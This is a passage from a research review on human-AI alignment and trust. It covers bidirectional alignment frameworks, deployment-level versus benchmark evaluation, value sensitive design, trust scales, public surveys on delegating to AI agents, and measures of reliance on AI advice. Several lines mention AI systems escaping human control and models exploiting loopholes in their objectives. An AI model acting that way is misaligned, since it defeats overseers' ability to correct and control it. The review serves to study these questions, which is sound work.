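Users and AI systems can sometimes reach agreement after the AI acts. If a coding assistant produces a nearly correct program, editing it may take less effort than refining the request. But an agent buying a ticket should ask first, because the ticket costs money and may not be refundable. Agreement about the process can also come afterwards. Terry and colleagues describe a research system in which an AI writes spreadsheet code and then translates it into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the system generates new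 code from them.

Those editable steps help with all three kinds of alignment, so the categories overlap. The payment problem could equally count as a gap in the specification, since nobody had said which account to use. The framework is probably more useful as a checklist for designers than as a way to count failures, because two researchers could reasonably classify the same failure differently. Terry and colleagues illustrate it with existing products and research systems but don't test it. Studies with participants are needed to find out whether people get better results when designers follow it.

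*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) argues that closer alignment does not always improve task outcomes. Alignment affects how much effort people and AI spend on coordinating, but the outcome also depends on whether they keep exploring alternatives. An agent that quickly settles on the traveller's first idea saves them both effort, but it may never mention that the train takes about as long.

### Alignment in both directions

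The traveller changes as well. In *SPEAR*, a user who has had several good bookings begins to check only the agent's summary and lets it book anything under $400 without asking. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that most alignment research misses such changes because it treats alignment as a one-way process of fitting AI to people. They searched publications in HCI, language processing and machine learning from January 2019 to January 2024, and narrowed 34,213 results to 411 papers. From these they built a framework around four questions:

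1. Which human values have researchers studied, and how do people specify them?
2. How can developers build these values into AI?
3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI?
4. How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI?

They group the first pair as "aligning AI to humans" and the second as "aligning humans to AI". Following Gabriel's analysis, they want AI to be aligned with values, and they want it to fit many groups with different values rather than an average person. To classify values, they started with a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, which covers values such as security, achievement and benevolence, and added things people want from tools, such as usability. Some values in the resulting list, including loyalty and protecting the environment, did not appear in any of the papers they reviewed.

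The review also found gaps in the research. Researchers evaluated AI automatically far more often than with people, and seldom studied how users could adjust a system while using it. They wrote a great deal about explaining particular AI decisions, but much less about teaching people the general skills to use and question AI. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than its user. The effects of AI on social relationships and society remained largely unexplored. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards computing. Sociologists and economists also study social effects, so the sample may partly explain that last gap.

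The phrase "aligning humans to AI" can be read as asking people to adjust to a product that does not suit them. This seems objectionable, because the maker should change the product instead. Some of the paper's wording supports this reading. The abstract describes the aim as helping people and society "adjust to AI advancements", and one proposed research direction is to adapt society to the latest AI.

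But the same half of the framework includes auditing deployed systems for bias, regulating them and intervening when they go wrong. The definition lists critiquing AI alongside adapting to it, and one goal is for people to be able to spot and stop an AI system's risky strategies. Someone who audits a hiring system and forces its owner to fix it has hardly aligned themselves to the system. The objection therefore applies more to the label than to most of what it covers. The label still does some harm, because it covers both learning to live with a system and learning to challenge it, and a company could cite it to support only learning to live with the system.

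The framework lacks a way to tell good adaptation from bad. *SPEAR* offers one by counting human adaptation as an improvement in alignment only if people's expectations and reliance come closer to what the system can really do. A user who comes to expect an agent to remember their airport preference, when it cannot do so reliably, has adapted badly. This test is sensible, but it does not fully answer the objection. A traveller who learns that an agent often ignores baggage fees, and starts checking every fee by hand, has accurate expectations but is doing work that the agent's maker should have made unnecessary. So researchers also need to record who adapted and how much effort it took.

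*Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that when an AI and a simulated human partner adapted to each other, they succeeded on 85.5% of trials in a shared navigation task, compared with 70.3% for one-way methods. Because the partner was a computer program that loses nothing by changing its habits, the result cannot show whether the same adaptation would be good for a person. The paper calls for tests with people and says that limits on how far AI should shape human thinking need broader consideration.

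### Testing a model and testing a product

Developers often measure alignment with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that these scores say less about products than people assume. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

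B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour, M is the trained model, S is the scaffolding around it (the instructions, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including who uses it, for what task and under whose oversight.

They illustrate this with two medical products built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction directly to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Because M is identical in both, any test of M alone must give them the same score, even though they behave differently in a way that could matter to a patient. A test of the model can replace a test of the product only if S and C are held constant or make no difference.

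Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want researchers to say at which of four levels they collected their evidence. Model-level evidence is about how training changed the model, and response-level evidence is about single outputs, such as whether an agent states a fare correctly. At the interaction level, a researcher might check whether the agent asks which airport the traveller prefers and still follows that preference ten messages later. Deployment-level evidence also covers the company's payment rules and the staff who enforce them.

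To see what existing benchmarks cover, the team had two trained coders, who were not among the authors, score 11 of them on eight features of interaction. A benchmark scored 0 if it did not measure a feature, 1 if it measured the feature partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders later added five more benchmarks. The first three features came from Terry and colleagues. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping users check the output. On users' control over the process, 15 scored 0 and one, which tests agents that use tools under company policies, scored 1.

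Using realistic data in benchmarks did not close the gap. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations with chatbots, but it rates a single response at a time, so its scores cannot show whether a user managed to correct a misunderstanding. Four benchmarks tested interaction in some depth, but they covered largely different parts of it. Only one explicitly measured how the work of repairing misunderstandings is divided between the user and the system, a measurement needed to judge the case of the traveller checking baggage fees.

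Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss the objection that their scoring scheme favours HCI because its features come from HCI papers, so benchmarks that machine-learning researchers built for other purposes were bound to do badly. They do not claim that the scheme is neutral or complete. They accept that a scheme built around, say, whether models exploit loopholes in their objectives would produce a different audit, but argue that it would add to theirs without contradicting it. They also point out that some of their features correspond to established concerns in AI safety. For instance, support for checking output resembles the problem of supervising systems whose work is hard for people to judge.

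The reply is persuasive about the scheme, since a different one would not make these 16 benchmarks measure something they leave out. The audit is weaker in its choice of benchmarks. Several, such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so we would expect them to ignore users. The audit also included none of the benchmarks that score whether a model's citations support its statements, which would be the most likely exceptions to its finding. It therefore better supports the conclusion that widely used benchmarks neglect the user's ability to check output than the conclusion that no benchmark measures anything similar.

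The team also tested whether scaffolding makes a difference. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, and coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which set had been used. When the instructions asked for help with checking, Claude's average score for providing it rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever the instructions, and Llama changed little. So designers cannot assume that scaffolding that works with one model will work with another. The coders rated what the models wrote and no users took part, so a reply full of sources and caveats would score well even if users skipped all of it.

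### Social impact and the people around the user

An AI agent can satisfy its user completely and still cause trouble for others. If it reserves refundable seats on five flights while a traveller decides which to take, other passengers may find those flights full. Such effects are part of social impact, which covers what AI does to people's lives, relationships and institutions, including those of people who never use it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or also find ways to account for other people's preferences, goals and well-being.

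Researchers disagree about whether social impact is part of alignment. Jha and colleagues find three competing meanings of "AI alignment" in the technical literature. In the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. In the second, a system is misaligned if its outputs in deployment create or worsen undesirable social trends. The third concerns future systems that might pursue goals of their own and escape human control. A recommendation system that maximises clicks as its designers wanted is aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second if it polarises its audience.

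Progress in one sense of alignment can be a setback in another. Jha and colleagues give the example of making language models produce fewer false statements, which would limit misinformation, but people who worry about losing control of AI may object that it also makes the systems more capable. A researcher who reports that a technique "improves alignment" should say which kind. For HCI, it seems clearer to use "alignment" for the fit between a system and particular people and to treat social impact as a separate question, since a system can fit its users perfectly and still have bad consequences for everyone else.

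HCI researchers had terms for discussing human values in design before they adopted the word "alignment". In value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s, designers consider human values throughout a project. They begin by identifying direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For software that reads X-rays, the doctor is a direct stakeholder and the patient is an indirect one.

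Designers then combine three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out which values are at stake and where these conflict. For example, a hospital may want to reuse patients' scans to improve the software, while patients want privacy. In an empirical investigation, they question and observe the people concerned, including patients. In a technical investigation, they examine how particular features help or hinder each value, such as whether the software could improve without the scans leaving the hospital. This is far more specific than aligning a system with "human values", and a team that followed it would have to say whose values it meant, which 91% of the papers in Smart and colleagues' sample did not do. However, it does not settle whose values should take priority when the hospital and the patients disagree, a difficulty Gabriel also reached through philosophy.

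Some indirect stakeholders are subject to decisions they did not ask an AI system to make. Software may score a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge, or rank a job applicant for a recruiter. Terry and colleagues explicitly limit their three kinds of alignment to end users, who here are the judge and the recruiter. A risk-scoring tool could interpret the judge's request correctly, let the judge control how it works and make its results easy to check, and still be unfair to defendants, who have no interface to it. In the discussion below her post, Hullman points to a paper which argues that predicting individuals' behaviour to decide on release, hiring or welfare was a bad idea from the start, and that no better interface can fix it. A usability study of the judge would not detect this problem, because such a study is designed on the assumption that the tool should exist.

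Shen and colleagues include people who don't use AI but are affected by it among the "humans" in their framework, but they are harder to study. An experimenter can recruit people to use a chatbot for an hour, but has no comparable way to recruit everyone those users will later affect.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes studying a risk at three levels, using misinformation as an example. At the capability level, researchers test how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction level, they study whether people believe these statements, which may depend on who is using the system, for what purpose and whether it labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact level, they study the effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which also depend on institutions such as fact-checkers.

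The answers can differ between levels. A system that is nearly always right may mislead more people than one that often makes mistakes, if people check the error-prone system but have stopped checking the reliable one. An effect too small to detect in one person's conversations may matter when millions of people have them. Other effects exist only across many people. If everyone asks the same few systems for help with writing, each person's work may improve while everyone's work becomes more alike.

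Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested capability, while few examined interaction or systemic impact. About 75% covered only text. Even well-studied risks had narrow coverage. The 83 evaluations of whether systems misrepresent or demean social groups largely omitted traits such as age, religion and disability. The collection ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which left little time to study its effects on society, and the counts may well be different now.

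The more recent scheme by Vishwarupe and colleagues goes only part of the way towards that third level. Its deployment level covers an organisation's workflow, policies and oversight, but the context in its formula includes only the system's users and supervisors, not the defendant or the job applicant. The CHI 2026 workshop that Shen and colleagues organised still listed how to measure collective well-being and economic impact as open research questions. These effects are hard to measure partly because, once nearly everyone uses a technology or deals with people who do, researchers have few unaffected people left for comparison.

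## Questionnaires and opinion surveys

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject did so. If trust is an attitude, questionnaires are a reasonable starting point, because people can report attitudes that an observer could only infer. Researchers mainly use scales and opinion surveys. A scale is a set of statements that together measure one construct in each person, such as a doctor's trust in X-ray software. In an opinion survey, researchers ask a large sample a few broad questions.

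### Building and testing a trust scale

A scale contains several statements because the answer to any one of them depends partly on chance. A doctor might read "dependable" as "never crashes" and rate the software lower because of a frozen screen. Such accidents tend to cancel out over eight or twelve statements.

Researchers first write the statements, ideally from a definition of the construct, or borrow them from older scales. In 2000 Jian and colleagues published a scale for trust in automation, which is now the most used scale in research on trust in AI. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "the system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "the system is deceptive". To get one trust score, a researcher reverses the unfavourable ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and averages all 12. In 2023 Hoffman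 and colleagues proposed the Trust in AI scale, drawing on older scales including Jian's. It has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, and only one, "I am wary of the AI", is unfavourable.

Neither scale had been fully tested with AI. Hoffman's team published no evidence of their scale's validity, and researchers who borrowed Jian's often reworded it without checking whether it still worked. Scharowski and colleagues tested both in an online experiment with 1,485 US adults. Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Participants filled in both scales after each video.

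The next step is factor analysis, which tests whether the statements measure one thing. If a single attitude lies behind all the answers, each answer can be written as

x_i = λ_i T + e_i

where x_i is the rating of statement i, T is the person's trust, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly that statement reflects trust, and e_i is everything else that affects the rating. With all of these on a standard scale, the model predicts that any two statements correlate by the product of their loadings. Two statements with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. The researcher compares the predictions with the real correlations and summarises the mismatch in a few indices. Scharowski and colleagues used these three, with the usual thresholds.

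| Model | CFI (at least 0.95) | SRMR (at most 0.08) | RMSEA (below 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian's scale, one factor | 0.887 | 0.085 | 0.157 |
| Jian's scale, separate trust and distrust factors, two statements removed | 0.961 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| Trust in AI scale, one factor | 0.986 | 0.021 | 0.073 |

The one-factor version of Jian's scale failed on every index. The Trust in AI scale passed two and narrowly missed the third, at a level many statisticians still accept. The team then ran an exploratory factor analysis on Jian's scale, which groups statements based on patterns in people's answers. The favourable statements formed one group and the unfavourable ones another, but two statements did not fit this pattern neatly. "I am wary of the AI" belonged about equally to both groups. "I am familiar with the AI" belonged weakly to the first, which makes sense because people can be familiar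 with a system they don't trust.

Removing those two statements and scoring trust and distrust separately improved the fit, but the revised scale came close to fitting the data for only one of the four videos, the one with the failing chatbot. The team also seems to have tested the changes on the same answers that suggested them, which tends to make a model's fit look better than it is. The Trust in AI scale fit the data for all four videos, though one fit index was out of range for the good chatbot. This scale includes the statement about being wary, which the team dropped from Jian's scale.

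Researchers also report internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Trust in AI scale had an alpha of 0.95, which for eight statements implies an average correlation of about 0.7. A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures one thing, although it is easy to misread that way. Alpha rises with the number of statements, so 12 statements with an average correlation of only 0.4 reach 0.89, even if they divide into two separate groups. A researcher who reported only alpha for Jian's scale could easily have missed the problem that factor analysis found.

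Finally, researchers compare the scale with other measures. Scores on the Trust in AI scale correlated at 0.93 with the trust half of Jian's scale, so the two rank people almost identically, though partly because one borrowed from the other. They correlated at only 0.37 with positive mood, so the scale does not just measure how cheerful people felt. They correlated at 0.88 with a measure of situational trust, which its developers consider related to general trust but distinct from it. A correlation that high raises doubt about whether participants separated the two.

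Scores also varied with the AI's performance. On the Trust in AI scale, the good chatbot averaged 3.55 out of 5 and the bad one 1.73. This resembles Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust. But the bad chatbot said the sky was brown, so it was easy to tell from the good one, and the result doesn't show whether the scale could separate two competent chatbots. Lee and See's definition of trust also requires people to have something of their own at stake, which these participants did not.

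### Whether to measure distrust separately

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust. Scharowski and colleagues recommend separate scores for trust and distrust, and their strongest argument is that a low trust score is ambiguous. Someone who has never used a chatbot and someone who has caught one inventing references may both score low, but only the second has a reason to be wary. Researchers who want people to distrust untrustworthy systems need to be able to distinguish between these two cases.

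Trust and distrust might also coexist. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references. This person is high in both trust and distrust, and better calibrated than someone who accepts everything or nothing.

The data give some support for treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions. Trust and distrust scores from Jian's scale correlated at −0.67, whereas perfect opposites would approach −1. Correcting for the imperfect consistency of both scores strengthens the correlation only to about −0.74. Distrust also correlated more strongly with negative emotion (0.46) than trust did (−0.32). An earlier validation of the scale with ordinary automation found the same two factors.

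The second factor could also come from the wording, since every distrust statement in Jian's scale is worded negatively and every trust statement positively. People often respond differently to negative statements whatever their content, because they read them carelessly or dislike agreeing with harsh words such as "underhanded". Either habit would produce a second factor even if trust and distrust were a single attitude. A better test would add negatively worded statements about competence, such as "the AI is unreliable", and check whether they group with the trust or the distrust statements. Scharowski and colleagues say that their study cannot settle whether trust has one dimension or two.

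The poetry example also gives less support for a separate distrust score than it appears to. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, that person trusts the chatbot under one contract but not another, so a survey could capture the difference by asking for one trust score for poems and another for references. A newcomer could still score low out of ignorance, and that alone seems reason enough to include a separate distrust score, or at least a "don't know" option.

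### What 45 questionnaire studies measured

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles published before December 2023 that measured trust in AI with more than one question. Thirteen started from Mayer's definition, and another thirteen gave no clear definition. One defined trust as the belief and intention to keep adopting an algorithm. On a questionnaire based on that definition, a customer who plans to cancel a chatbot subscription because the price went up would appear to have lost trust in the chatbot.

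The reviewers then classified the statements themselves, counting those about competence or reliability as cognitive and those about benevolence or care as affective. All but two studies included cognitive statements, but only 24 included affective ones. In the other 21, participants who had grown attached to a virtual assistant could not report it in the questionnaire. Aquilino and colleagues suggest matching the questionnaire to the system, with more weight on affective trust for human-like systems and on cognitive trust where errors are dangerous. This is sensible, but a questionnaire about a human-like chatbot that gives medical advice would need both kinds of statement.

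The team excluded conference papers, partly because they expected journals to review psychological measures more strictly. This excluded CHI and most other venues where HCI researchers publish, so the counts describe neighbouring fields better than HCI itself. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, found similar inconsistency in definitions and measures across 40 articles.

### What people have in mind when a pollster asks about AI

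Pollsters seldom have room for 12 statements about one system, so they ask broader questions. When the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed American adults in 2025, half felt more concern than excitement about AI in everyday life, and most wanted a greater say in how it affects them personally. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) cite these results in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* as a sign of public ambivalence. The results don't measure distrust, though, since a translator may be more concerned than excited because she expects AI to do her job well.

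Another problem with asking people whether they trust "AI" is that they decide for themselves what the term refers to. One respondent might think of a chatbot and consider whether its answers are usually right. Another might think of hospital software and judge whether the hospital would buy something unsafe. A third might think of the company behind the chatbot and what it does with people's conversations. All three might choose "somewhat", and the pollster would count their answers as the same opinion.

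Survey designers can reduce this ambiguity by defining "AI" for respondents. The *AI Trends Wave2 Survey* from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, explains that the term covers language-based systems like ChatGPT and Claude as well as Siri and Alexa. This excludes hospital systems, but respondents could still be judging either a voice assistant that sets kitchen timers or a chatbot that drafts contracts.

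Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults how much they trusted an AI agent with each of several concrete tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.33 for learning and skill development but 2.49 for mental health and emotional support. Because the same people answered the same question about each task, a survey that asked only about "AI" could have produced any average in that range, depending on which task came to mind. A separate question asked whether the agent might put the platform's business goals ahead of the user's needs, which distinguishes suspicion of the company from distrust of the software.

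*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) measured acceptance, which differs from trust because people can trust a system's accuracy and still find it unacceptable for a machine to decide who leaves prison. It presented seven scenarios in two survey waves, one before and one after the surge in generative AI. Average acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven. Across all scenarios, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, and the share calling it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.07% to 10.47%. Acceptance was lowest in both waves for releasing prisoners, stopping a patient's therapy and hiring.

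"I don't know" answers also fell, from 1.89% to 0.67%, but that change is too small to explain the six-point rise in outright rejection, so opinion does seem to have hardened. The survey can't show whether chatbots caused this, because everyone surveyed lived through the chatbot boom.

### Following the same people over time

Comparing percentages from two surveys shows that opinion changed, but not whose. Researchers use a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly, to find out who changed their mind.

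A summary from the podcast network WRKdefined describes a six-wave study of over 1,000 US participants. Over ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced in personal contexts, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, or saw it as more human-like, were more willing to delegate and disclose. The summary gives no figures for the size of the decline.

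The study is probably IWM's own panel, though the summary does not name it. IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* documents six US waves from September 2024 to July 2025. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate tasks and disclose information among the project's interests.

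If so, the decline should be interpreted carefully, because most of the panel left. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the sixth. Suppose half the panel rates its willingness to delegate at 4 and the other half at 2. If everyone who answered 4 stops responding, the average drops from 3 to 2 although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can guard against this by comparing each person's answers across waves. Ehrhardt's planned analysis subtracts each person's own average from their scores, then tests whether people who find AI creepier than they usually do trust it less in the next wave.

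Another complication is that Ehrhardt's trust questions concern each participant's "favorite LLM based AI". Someone who switches chatbots in March is rating a different product in May, so an apparent change in trust may reflect the switch. Being in a panel could also affect participants, since psychologists have found that answering questions about a behaviour can alter it. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a trust questionnaire influences how much people later depend on AI.

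WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration, with people learning what AI is good for. That is possible, but confirming it would also require data on how well the systems performed. If the systems were improving while people grew more reluctant, some participants' views of AI may have become less accurate.

Trust can also change direction over much shorter periods. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports three surveys of students using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Before starting, students on average disagreed slightly with six statements expressing trust in it. More of them reported rising trust right after first using it, and more reported falling trust after extended use. A researcher who surveyed them only after the first session would have concluded that experience builds trust.

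### What people would hand over to an agent

Wheeler and colleagues ran a survey from April to July 2026 about agents that could complete whole tasks. They wrote 45 scenarios, such as booking travel, adjusting home heating and suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms, across nine areas of life. Each participant saw one scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 evaluations. For each scenario, participants imagined that an AI system could do the task completely and answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?", from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

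Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). Overall, 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". Personal finance was near the middle (2.07), but it had the second-largest share of people who wanted no automation (18.7%) and the third-largest share who wanted full automation (17.0%). A personal finance agent designed for the average customer would therefore suit rather few customers.

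*If AI Can Do It, It Should* (2026) similarly found that future professionals strongly accepted AI for repetitive and data-driven tasks but resisted it for interpersonal ones.

These results do not confirm the panel's, although people in both studies seem protective of what is personal. Wheeler's survey was taken only once, so it cannot confirm a decline; mental health may have scored just as low two years earlier. Participants also wanted less automation at work (1.96) than in planning their own trips, so their preferences do not divide between work and private life. They may divide between tasks people mainly want finished and tasks they value doing themselves, since participants who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it.

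The two studies also seem to disagree about experience. In Wheeler's survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, while the panel grew less willing over time. Both can be true, because people who like the idea of automating a task are more likely to have tried it. The direction of cause is also unclear in Wheeler's strongest result, that each extra point of trust in the agent went with 0.47 points more desired automation. Trust may lead people to delegate, or people who want to be rid of a chore may rate the agent more generously. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the other factors were taken into account.

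When participants described in their own words how the AI should work, 66.2% of usable answers asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked it to carry out the task, with some asking for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps control. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The evidence that people want to keep control is limited, since only 8.8% of answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. The rest may have taken this for granted or not cared about it. One researcher coded the answers and discussed only the ambiguous cases with colleagues.

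These participants were also not typical of the public that Pew surveyed. All had used AI, 54% used language models at least daily, and 61.9% had a positive view of AI. The team recruited some through their own contacts and others through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The differences between tasks may well hold for the wider public, but the overall level of desire for automation probably doesn't.

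The questions were also hypothetical, so participants did not hand over anything. When asked what they would pay once for each service, they gave a median answer of $10, and one answer was $200,000. People answering a hypothetical question can be generous, bold or cautious without consequences. They also have to imagine an agent that works, whereas with a real one they would encounter problems such as an expired payment card or the wrong airport.

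### Reported conduct and deserved trust

Self-report is the right evidence for what people believe, want and fear, and good sampling can show how widespread those views are. Self-report is weaker evidence of what people do, even when researchers ask about the present instead of an imagined future. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Twenty per cent said AI now handled at least one task they had previously passed to a coworker or contractor. Depending on the task, 25% to 57% of the workers who did it said they used AI for it.

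These answers come closer to behaviour than Wheeler's do, because respondents report something they say has happened. But they still have to remember it and identify its cause correctly. An office manager who stopped hiring a freelance designer when the budget shrank, and later began making posters with AI, could honestly answer either way. People may also leave out uses that their employer forbids. The answers also don't show whether respondents accepted bad output, which matters because reported trust and actual reliance can differ even within a single experiment.

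People's ratings also cannot establish whether a system deserves their trust. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Participants held 551 conversations with it, mostly on topics from their everyday use, and frequently failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had detected anything wrong. Those who began with more trust were also less likely to flag problems. The researchers suggest that participants judged the chatbot largely by how useful and capable it seemed, and treated its output as the product of deliberate reasoning. A survey taken after the session would have made their increased trust look well informed, even though many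 of them had looked for faults and missed them.

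## How experiments measure reliance on AI advice

Experimenters test whether people accept wrong advice by having them make decisions for which the experimenters know the correct answers. Most use the judge-advisor design, in which an advisor makes a recommendation and a judge makes the final decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to research on how people use advice from other people. Studies with an AI advisor, usually a classifier, surged around 2020.

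### One decision, step by step

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical version online with 200 participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged 16 more without it. Each judgement had four steps:

1. The participant read the review without any advice and classified it as genuine or fake.
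2. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's classification appeared. About half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.
4. The participant kept or changed their answer and rated their confidence again.

In one experiment, participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment of 5.83 euros. Other experiments add steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to identify the features that the AI's explanation highlighted, to show that they had read it, and some received advice from several AIs, one after another.

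The answer in step 1 distinguishes this design. When a participant's final answer matches the AI's, it lets the experimenter check whether the advice changed the participant's mind or only confirmed it.

Experimenters also decide how often the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, so it would normally have misclassified about two reviews in 16, too few to show how a participant handles bad advice. The team therefore chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on eight of the 16. Participants received much less accurate advice than the model would normally give, and nobody told them how accurate it was.

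### Showing the advice at once

In a concurrent design, the task and the advice appear together and the participant answers once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, focus on this design because in many real settings people do not make their own decision before they see the AI's. They also point out that people who have already given an answer may stick to it. Experimenters can estimate unaided accuracy from a separate group that gets no advice, but they cannot tell how a particular participant would have answered a particular case without advice.

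Whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer can change how they behave. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one of their three experiments, some of the advice appeared only after a participant had given an answer that differed from the AI's. Participants were less likely to follow this advice than advice they saw from the start, even when it was correct. A judge-advisor experiment may therefore underestimate how much people would rely on a product that shows its advice immediately. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who are closer to the intended users of such products.

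### Measuring reliance in 100 decisions

Suppose a doctor in a judge-advisor experiment reads 100 wrist X-rays and answers "fracture" or "no fracture" for each before seeing the software's advice. The doctor and the software are both right on 50 X-rays and both wrong on 10. Only the software is right on 30, and only the doctor is right on 10, so the doctor alone scores 60% and the software alone 80%. After seeing the advice, the doctor switches to the correct answer on 18 of the 30 X-rays where only the software was right. On the 10 where only the doctor was right, the doctor keeps 4 answers and switches to the wrong one on 6. The other answers stay the same, so the doctor's final accuracy is 50 + 18 + 4, or 72%.

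*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simple measures of reliance:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all decisions = (50 + 10 + 18 + 6) / 100 = 84%

Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / cases of initial disagreement = (18 + 6) / 40 = 60%

Neither accounts for whether the advice was correct. Researchers have traditionally measured over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, which for this doctor is 16 of 20, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of correct advice that the person rejects, which here is 12 of 80, or 15%.

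Schemmer and colleagues object that this count mixes two kinds of error. In ten of the 16 cases, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so the software did not talk the doctor into it. They propose two measures that require initial disagreement:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice = 18 / 30 = 0.6

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice = 4 / 10 = 0.4

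By this count, the doctor accepts wrong advice in 6 of 10 cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) instead divides those six cases by all 40 initial disagreements. The same doctor's over-reliance is 80%, 60% or 15% depending on the formula, so a reader cannot compare two studies without knowing what each divided by.

RAIR and RSR are most informative together. An RAIR of 0.6 means that the doctor switched to correct advice 60% of the time. An RSR of 0.4 means that the doctor also switched to wrong advice 60% of the time. When the doctor and the AI disagreed, the doctor was therefore no better at telling good advice from bad than someone tossing a weighted coin. In general, RAIR and RSR add up to 1 when a person can't tell good advice from bad, and to more than 1 when they can at least partly do so.

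This is not visible in the traditional figures, by which the doctor accepted 85% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice. The difference arises only because the doctor's first answers matched the software's more often when the software was right, but it looks like slight discernment.

Either measure can also mislead when read alone. In Schemmer and colleagues' group without highlighting, participants switched to correct advice about 30% of the time (an RAIR of 0.30) and to wrong advice about 28% of the time (an RSR of 0.72). These participants seem mostly to have been reluctant to switch at all, although Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

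### When accuracy and discernment conflict

A doctor who always followed the software would score 80%, with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A more discerning doctor might adopt 15 of the 30 correct suggestions and keep 9 of the 10 correct first answers, but would score only 74%. Judged by accuracy alone, the first doctor is better, despite adding nothing to the software's performance.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate only if the final accuracy is higher than both the person's and the AI's alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In this example, that means

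50 + 30 × RAIR + 10 × RSR > 80

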